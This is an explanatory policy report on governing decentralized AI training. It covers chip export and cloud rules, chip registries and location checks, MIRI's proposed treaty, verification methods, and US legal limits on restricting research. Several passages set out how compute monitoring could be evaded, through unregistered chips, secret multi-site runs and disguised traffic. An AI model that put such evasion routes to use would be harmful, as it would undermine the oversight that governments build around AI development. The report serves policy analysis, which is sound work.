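Export controls on chips do not stop people in different countries from pooling chips they already own, because the machines in a decentralized run exchange model updates and no chip crosses a border. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would also have restricted exports of certain model weights. BIS never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

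### Checks on cloud customers

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license if it knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world. It sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its numbers:

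TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 30% of their theoretical speed, that many H100s could complete about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, four times the training compute of Covenant-72B. That run's active peers had a combined TPP of about 7 million, so a Chinese company could have rented the entire network without reaching the limit.

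Suppliers must ask a data center's operator whether its customers have ties to restricted countries. If the operator won't answer, the rules treat the supplier as knowing of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The operator needs a license if it later starts serving a customer with such ties. Operators that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

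The limit applies to single data centers and to "linked data centers", which Katten says include digitally connected sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. The revoked Executive Order 14110 counted only chips in the same data center, so the new rule is better suited to multi-site training. It still depends on suppliers and operators recognizing that sites belong together, which is difficult when the sites have different owners.

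In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks was too slow to stop developers from splitting a training run among cloud companies. The November rule is a step forward, but its checks mainly concern who owns or controls the customer. An American or European developer could rent any amount of computing power under the rule without having to say what it was for.

Decentralized runs also don't fit the rule well, because contributors pool their chips in a shared project instead of renting them to one customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers rented computing power used to train models for companies from restricted countries, which could include a run organized by a Chinese company. It is less clear how the rule would treat an open-weight model that anyone, including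 Chinese companies, can download.

Congress may go further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who has each chip, every change of owner and the chip's disposal. Rahman considers registries especially useful against illicit distributed training. Such training is less efficient than training in one place, so a developer needs more chips for the same result, and a good registry would leave few chips unaccounted for.

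A registry is only as good as the information in it. Location verification would let officials check part of that information from a distance:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. The time for the round trip therefore sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

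maximum distance in km = 300 × milliseconds / 2

If an exporter has sold a chip to a data center in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most 900 km away. It can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 through ordinary fiber.

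A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, provided that no one has copied its key. A slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is near or far. Every millisecond of delay in network equipment adds 150 km to the possible distance, so the method can show roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building.

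#### What location checks miss

Location checks are mainly a tool against smuggling. A chip passes if it stays where its owner is allowed to keep it, regardless of what it computes or which other chips it works with. A decentralized training run could therefore use legally owned chips in ten countries without any of them failing a check.

Rahman argues that widespread location checks would rule out illicit distributed training, because officials could track down the machines and would notice if many of them stopped replying. This seems too strong, because officials who knew roughly where the chips were would still need a reason to suspect a particular group of owners.

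#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, like the AI Overwatch Act, it had been cleared for the defense bill but was not yet law. Eastland reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking each chip's location or monitoring inventories. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year after enactment to do so.

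Signal-delay checks are only one option under the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company statements as alternatives. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version refers to "periodic" audits, because owners can prepare for inspections unless they are random or come at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical rather than legal.

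The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about it.

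Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. Eastland reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies specializing in AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track where processors are located for US government audits. This shows that tracking works with cooperative customers. It is harder to build a mechanism that still works when the owner tries to defeat it.

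The bill covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It would not create a register of the many chips in the United States.

### Time-limited licenses

Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid license, which an authority would have to renew from time to time. If the authority refused, the chip would stop working when the license ran out.

Withholding licenses could stop a distributed training run more directly than the other measures, because the authority wouldn't have to visit hundreds of sites. But it would have to know which chips were taking part. Otherwise it could only withhold licenses from large numbers of owners, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

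A related proposal, called "fixed set", would restrict fast connections to approved groups of chips. Rahman expects this to block the communication DiLoCo depends on, but that is doubtful because DiLoCo's main advantage is that it doesn't need fast connections. If the mechanism left ordinary internet speeds available, it would not stop a run like Covenant-72B. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites other researchers who call the usefulness of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" for the same reason.

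No current chip has either mechanism. According to Rahman, developers could add them to existing chips only if the chips already had suitable firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware).

### Registering clusters

The most detailed plan for registering chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would also limit training compute and research on AI methods.

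The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together over a network. The last condition covers decentralized runs, however slow their connections are.

Governments would have to:

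- find all covered clusters within 120 days and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit
- submit a register with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and update it every 90 days
- give two weeks' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and wait for approval
- treat broken chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction

Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

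Scher and colleagues prefer physical inspections because chips can't yet report reliably on their own use. They cite an estimate that secure mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. Producing new chips or adapting old ones would then take more time.

#### A limit on memory

The first version of the treaty measured clusters only by computing speed. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, explains that this version already prohibited secret distributed training, but that inspectors would have had trouble enforcing the ban. The team therefore added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

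Under the current definition, each Covenant-72B peer would be large enough on its own to require registration, because its eight B200s have about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, which exceeds the memory limit. A Pluralis-8B contributor with one gaming card would be far below both the speed and memory limits. The network as a whole would count as a cluster only if its combined speed or memory were high enough, and individual contributors might not know whether it did.

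#### Finding small clusters

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips. Governments would have to find smaller clusters within their own borders, for example by collecting sales records, requiring owners to report and questioning technicians. The treaty would therefore depend on each government searching its own territory honestly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could sabotage its own search, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

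### Detecting violations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking whether states follow agreed rules. The working paper, by researchers from RAND and other institutions, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet gone through formal peer review.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, some chips may need replacing |
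| Network taps | Devices compare the data exchanged between chips with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much computing took place, and trusted machines repeat parts of it | Unsolved technical problems, needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of those involved |
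| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Hard for other countries to verify |

Baker and colleagues address activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a run of Covenant-72B's size would fall outside their scope. But they say inspectors must also rule out large decentralized collections of chips.

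Taps and sensors are of limited use for finding unknown chips because inspectors must know where the chips are before they can attach a device. A training run with several hundred owners would also need devices at several hundred sites. People are a more promising source of information, and governments could start using it without waiting for new hardware.

#### Rewards for whistleblowers

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would apply this model to violations of chip export rules. Rahman proposes a similar program for unauthorized training runs.

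A company that secretly operated hundreds of sites would need many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of these people could report it. Whistleblowing is therefore more effective against scattered sites than against a single guarded building.

The argument for relying on whistleblowers is weaker for decentralized projects. Contributors may support the project's aims, and someone who rents out a graphics card may not know what the card is being used for. If a run is openly advertised, it is already public. Whistleblowing would mainly help against a secret project with paid staff, in a country where staff could safely report it.

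#### Short-notice inspections

Scher and colleagues also include challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspicious site. The United States and Russia set a precedent in nuclear arms control by inspecting each other's facilities up to 18 times a year.

Inspectors could use evidence from one site to find the rest of a network. But some training methods, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, tolerate the loss of machines, so closing one site might not interrupt the run. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections of suspected sites.

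### The MIRI study's recommendations

In a modeling study for MIRI published in May 2026, Rahman found that developers could use distributed training to get around current and proposed compute thresholds, at extra cost. Rahman recommends combining registries and location checks with whistleblower programs, memory limits, challenge inspections, financial investigations and ordinary intelligence work.

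Rahman rates registries with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programs also rate highly against private developers but poorly against states, since a program in one country has little reach into another country's secret projects. Memory limits and inspections rate as moderately effective against both. Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and expects monitoring internet traffic to help very little.

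These ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against a real attempt at evasion. The study also comes from the institute that proposed the treaty. It estimates that the memory limit would raise an evader's costs by roughly 50%, whereas MIRI's own earlier post said the limit would nearly double them. Either increase would discourage some developers, but a rich company or a state could afford it.

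Timing is another problem. Whistleblower programs and inspections could begin soon, but they work best when officials have some idea where to look. Location checks would help with this, but they depend largely on new chips, and chips without them will remain in use for years.

### How well the controls hold up

The main argument for controlling chips is that distributed training needs at least as much computing power as training in one place. By the estimate in the previous section, a three-month run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 2,800 B200s even with no loss of efficiency.

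Covenant-72B, the largest known permissionless run, supports this argument because its organizers expected every peer to have data center chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that fast memory accounts for nearly half the cost of some advanced chips. They suggest that export controls could also target memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers. Training over slow links between sites still requires both fast memory and this equipment.

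Gaming cards are a possible way around the controls, because people in most countries can buy them in a shop. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B used such cards, but that network was small. Completing 10²⁵ FLOP in three months would take about 170 times the network's average speed, even counting the machines that Pluralis supplied. The controls are much weaker against models the size of Pluralis-8B, which governments have the least reason to worry about.

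Chips already sold are a more serious gap. The 2,800 B200s for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP match about 6,400 H100s in theoretical speed, or 0.04% of the world total that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. A registry that covered 99% of the world's chips would still leave out enough chips for more than 20 such runs. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

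A developer would still have to gain control of thousands of the missing chips and keep them running for months. But newer training methods can combine different types of chips, so older ones remain useful alongside new ones that officials can track.

National borders weaken the controls further. INTELLECT-1 used machines in five countries, and in such a run each government can inspect only the machines on its own territory. The United States has more influence than most because its licensing rules follow chips abroad, but it can't easily stop people in other countries from pooling chips they own legally. A treaty would help only if the countries where contributors could find enough chips joined and enforced it.

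The controls therefore work best against developers who need many new data center chips, especially those in countries that can't buy them freely. They do little to stop an international project that uses a few thousand existing chips.

### The cost to researchers and open projects

The November rule burdens some organizations more than others. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports. A supplier therefore needs a license to send chips to a Brazilian university or startup, but not to an American company operating in Brazil. Customer checks also cost money, and a large cloud company can spread that cost over far more customers than a small one.

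The proposed treaty would affect many more people. Rahman thinks its memory limit would impose little burden because ordinary research workstations and single servers with eight H100s would fall below it. But Scher and colleagues give three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, and a university department could own that many. The department would have to register them and might have to give up physical control of them.

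The treaty would severely restrict open-source projects. Under its limits on training compute, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would have needed approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and the Marin project's current run would be illegal. The cluster rule would go further, because it applies even to small models. If volunteers' machines together exceeded the limit, they would have to be in declared facilities, which is impossible for computers in people's homes. Read literally, the rule would also cover the protein-folding project Folding@home.

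Governments could exempt such projects, but they would then have to check that no one misused the exemptions. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose confidential information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any action that would disable chips. The treaty's 16-chip limit is far below the thousands of chips they have in mind.

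Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that the current race is more likely than their treaty to concentrate power. Without those beliefs, it's hard to justify the strictest controls, which would keep volunteers from training even a model weaker than those anyone can already download.

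## Restricting research on the methods

Controls on chips leave gaps, so some researchers want governments to also restrict research on distributed training, to stop the methods from improving. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's treaty, whose hardware rules the previous section described.

### The case for restriction

More efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, and distributed training reduces the need to keep those chips in one place. Both make the chips harder to monitor.

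Scher and colleagues base their case mainly on efficiency gains. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, inspectors have to track clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and one after two and a half. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

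Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Distributed training had a similar jump when DiLoCo cut the number of exchanges 500-fold. Rules based on what slow connections allow today could be outdated within months.

A government can stop issuing export licenses, but it can't recall a published method. In one respect, this matters more for distributed training than for nuclear weapons, because a better way to train on scattered chips weakens the controls on hardware. Controls on uranium and plutonium keep working after a bomb design leaks, because building the bomb still requires one of those materials.

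The weight this deserves depends on how dangerous the resulting models would be. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Kryś and colleagues share many of MIRI's concerns about oversight but do not propose a research ban.

### What the treaty would prohibit

Article VIII of the treaty restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. It names distributed training explicitly, in two forms:

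- distributed or decentralized methods "that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence)
- training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the treaty's compute limits

The article also covers better general training algorithms, more efficient AI chips and advances in making them.

An international technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under government monitoring. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues included so many activities so that nobody could evade the rules by splitting a project among countries, for example by employing someone in a second country who operates chips in a third.

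Officials would have to judge the first kind of method by its effect, which is hard to foresee. DiLoCo's first experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters and enabled nothing dangerous, yet the method behind Covenant-72B builds on them. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, that harmless and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart.

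*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by covering much more. It restricts all distributed or decentralized training methods, and any training method optimized for consumer hardware. It would have covered the work behind the volunteers' 17-million-parameter Bengali model, and it would cover new ways to fine-tune a small model on one gaming card.

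### How governments would enforce it

Each country would need an agency that stays in contact with researchers, penalizes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China could also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues also mention incentives, modeled on the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work.

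They consider this feasible because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. But research on distributed training also comes from small startups and blockchain projects, so a list based on the top companies would miss many of the people involved.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 possible measures and gives decentralized training as an example of research that governments may want to prohibit. Under some of these measures, known organizations would register their research plans, let AI systems check their code and submit results for review before publication. Scher counts Prime Intellect among these organizations, alongside OpenAI and DeepSeek. For secret projects, he considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the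 most effective measures.

#### Small experiments are hard to find

Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Experiments on distributed training can be smaller still. Many of the SparseLoCo tests used a model with 512 million parameters. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, one such training run takes

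6 × 5.12 × 10⁸ × 1.02 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Eight H100s running at 30% of their theoretical speed would finish the experiment in less than four hours. They could also simulate all the replicas inside one server, because the effect on the model's loss doesn't depend on where the chips are. The experiment would then produce no unusual internet traffic.

Larger tests are easier to notice, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. The 10-billion-parameter model in the study by Charles and colleagues took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, just above the level at which the treaty requires approval. Inspectors would check the code of a run that large for new methods. But Scher concedes that this check can't stop anyone from using a new method on chips that inspectors don't know about. This gap is serious because the treaty restricts research on distributed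 training on the grounds that it makes such chips more useful.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. Automation could undo part of the effect, because once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, and interviewing researchers will reveal much less.

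### What a ban could still slow

The core methods are already public. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives its whole algorithm in two listings totalling 37 lines. Prime Intellect has published working software for DiLoCo, and the papers on SparseLoCo and Gauntlet explain how to compress updates and score strangers' work. If Rahman is right that a well-funded developer could already exceed the compute thresholds using only small sites, a ban on further research would come too late to remove that option.

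Supporters can reply that a ban needs only to prevent further progress. Several problems remain unsolved, but they don't matter equally to everyone who might want to avoid oversight:

| Unsolved problem | Who needs a solution | Could a ban slow progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping quality high with thousands of replicas | Projects that pool many small machines | Yes, because convincing tests need large runs |
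| Splitting models much larger than 8.6 billion parameters among contributors | Projects that use gaming cards | Yes, for the same reason |
| Detecting sabotage and backdoors | Projects open to strangers | Only partly, because small experiments are useful |
| Disguising the traffic between sites | Secret projects | Hardly, because the researchers would not publish anyway |

A company or government with a few dozen large sites of its own could do without solutions to the first three. A ban would therefore mainly hold back open projects, which are also the easiest to find. It would still hinder secret projects somewhat, because anyone planning a secret run can use the methods that open projects publish.

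### Other uses of the same research

Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep very large training runs going when chips fail. A ban on such work would make ordinary data centers less efficient, even if their owners did not intend to avoid oversight.

This objection is much weaker if governments adopt the whole treaty, which prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A million H100s at 30% of their theoretical speed would reach that limit in less than an hour, so there would be little legal use for a method that keeps a million chips training for months. Restricting the research makes more sense as part of a general halt than as a separate policy while companies may still train models of any size.

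Other uses of these methods would remain valuable during a halt. DiLoCo is a variant of federated averaging, which Google developed to train models on data on people's phones without collecting it. Hospitals could use such methods to train a diagnostic model together while each keeps its own patients' records, although the updates they exchange can still reveal some information. Kryś and colleagues add that countries could cooperate on a model without sending their data across borders.

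The treaty encourages research on applications such as medical diagnosis as long as it does not advance general abilities. That exemption clearly covers the hospitals' finished model, but it less clearly covers a better way to merge their updates, which might work equally well for a language model. Officials could classify such work as controlled rather than prohibited, but the researchers would then have to accept monitoring.

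Governments also need some of this research. Kryś and colleagues call for better simulations of training over slow links and for estimates of how much computing power people could pool. Without such studies, officials would have to guess how small a cluster their rules should cover.

Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could misuse some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programs much less prone to such misuse than the monitoring of researchers' devices.

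### What US law allows

US export rules cover technology and software as well as physical goods, but they exclude most of what people publish. *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR, text as of August 2026) exempts unclassified information that is available to the public and can be passed on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exemption also covers manuscripts and algorithms that researchers intend to publish and send to co-authors, journal editors or conference organizers.

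These rules therefore don't cover published papers or open-source code on distributed training. They do cover a company's unpublished methods, and the company may need a license to share a method with foreign employees if it belongs to a controlled category. The company can escape the rules by publishing the method, which is an odd result for anyone who wants to slow its spread.

The exemption has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for computer files that can directly control a machine to make a firearm. The government could try to add a third for training software, but it would have to defend the rule against challenges under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A treaty would not remove that obstacle, since treaties can't override the US Constitution.

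#### Encryption code

In the early 1990s, US export law treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995. A federal court held that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled the licensing system unconstitutional. The judges objected especially that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no right to a prompt court review.

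The ruling never became a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. But the government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the main question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were justified.

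The dispute over encryption rules is the closest legal parallel to restricting research on distributed training, because both concern code that anyone can copy and run. But a new law might succeed where the encryption rules failed if it defined the forbidden methods precisely and guaranteed a quick review. Encryption also had powerful supporters, since banks and software companies needed it to do business online, while far fewer companies depend on training models over the internet.

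#### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In September a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. Scher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court never had the chance to decide whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional.

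The judge in that case could rely on a law that Congress had passed specifically for nuclear secrets, but no comparable law exists for AI training methods. The government could also point to a weapon that already existed and could kill millions, whereas distributed training has so far produced models weaker than those anyone can download. Supporters of restriction would answer that waiting for proof of danger defeats the purpose. That position is coherent, but it would be hard to defend in a court that wants evidence of a specific and immediate harm.

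#### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US government advisory board, which could only make recommendations, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

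The board changed its position in March 2012 after reviewing revised versions, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export license before he submitted his revised paper, so not every country exempts research as broadly as the United States. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make dangerous viruses more contagious.

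The board had time to act because biologists usually sent their papers to journals before making them public, whereas AI researchers often post theirs online first. The flu experiments also required secure laboratories, most of which depend on public money, but someone can test a new training method on one rented server.

### Measures short of a ban

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with milder domestic restrictions on funding and publication, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law.

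Conditions on research grants are legally easier to impose than a ban because nobody has to accept a grant. However, conditions that restrict publication can bring the research under export control. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts basic research only if the researchers are free to publish it. LBNL, a US national laboratory, warns its staff that a project loses this exemption if a sponsor or the government has to approve publication. The rule itself is less strict, because research regains the exemption once the restrictions end, and researchers who voluntarily submit to government review keep it if they follow the outcome. A funding agency could therefore delay publication without permanently bringing the work under export control. But grant conditions would not affect most of the research described here, which companies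 and private investors have paid for.

Review before publication could cover private research too. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could do much of the reviewing quickly. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the US government forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. The law applies only to people who apply for patents, so it would not cover an open-source developer who posts code without seeking one. Compulsory review of all such code would raise the same constitutional question as the encryption license.

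Developers could also publish their results but hold back the code, which might delay copying by several months. Google DeepMind described DiLoCo in November 2023, and Prime Intellect released its own open-source version eight months later. A more complicated system might take longer to copy, but the delay would help only if governments used it, for example to update a threshold or look for unregistered chips.

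Voluntary norms avoid the legal problems. Scher and colleagues point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those biologists shared a concern about the risks, but many developers of decentralized training want to end the concentration of computing power, so they are unlikely to agree to a norm that protects it.

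Google could have more influence over the spread of these methods than a general agreement. Its researchers published DiLoCo, the streaming and decoupled versions of it, and the most thorough study of how it scales. The company could keep future work of this kind private without any new law. That would slow outsiders but not stop them, since DeMo, SparseLoCo and Pluralis's compression method all came from other groups.
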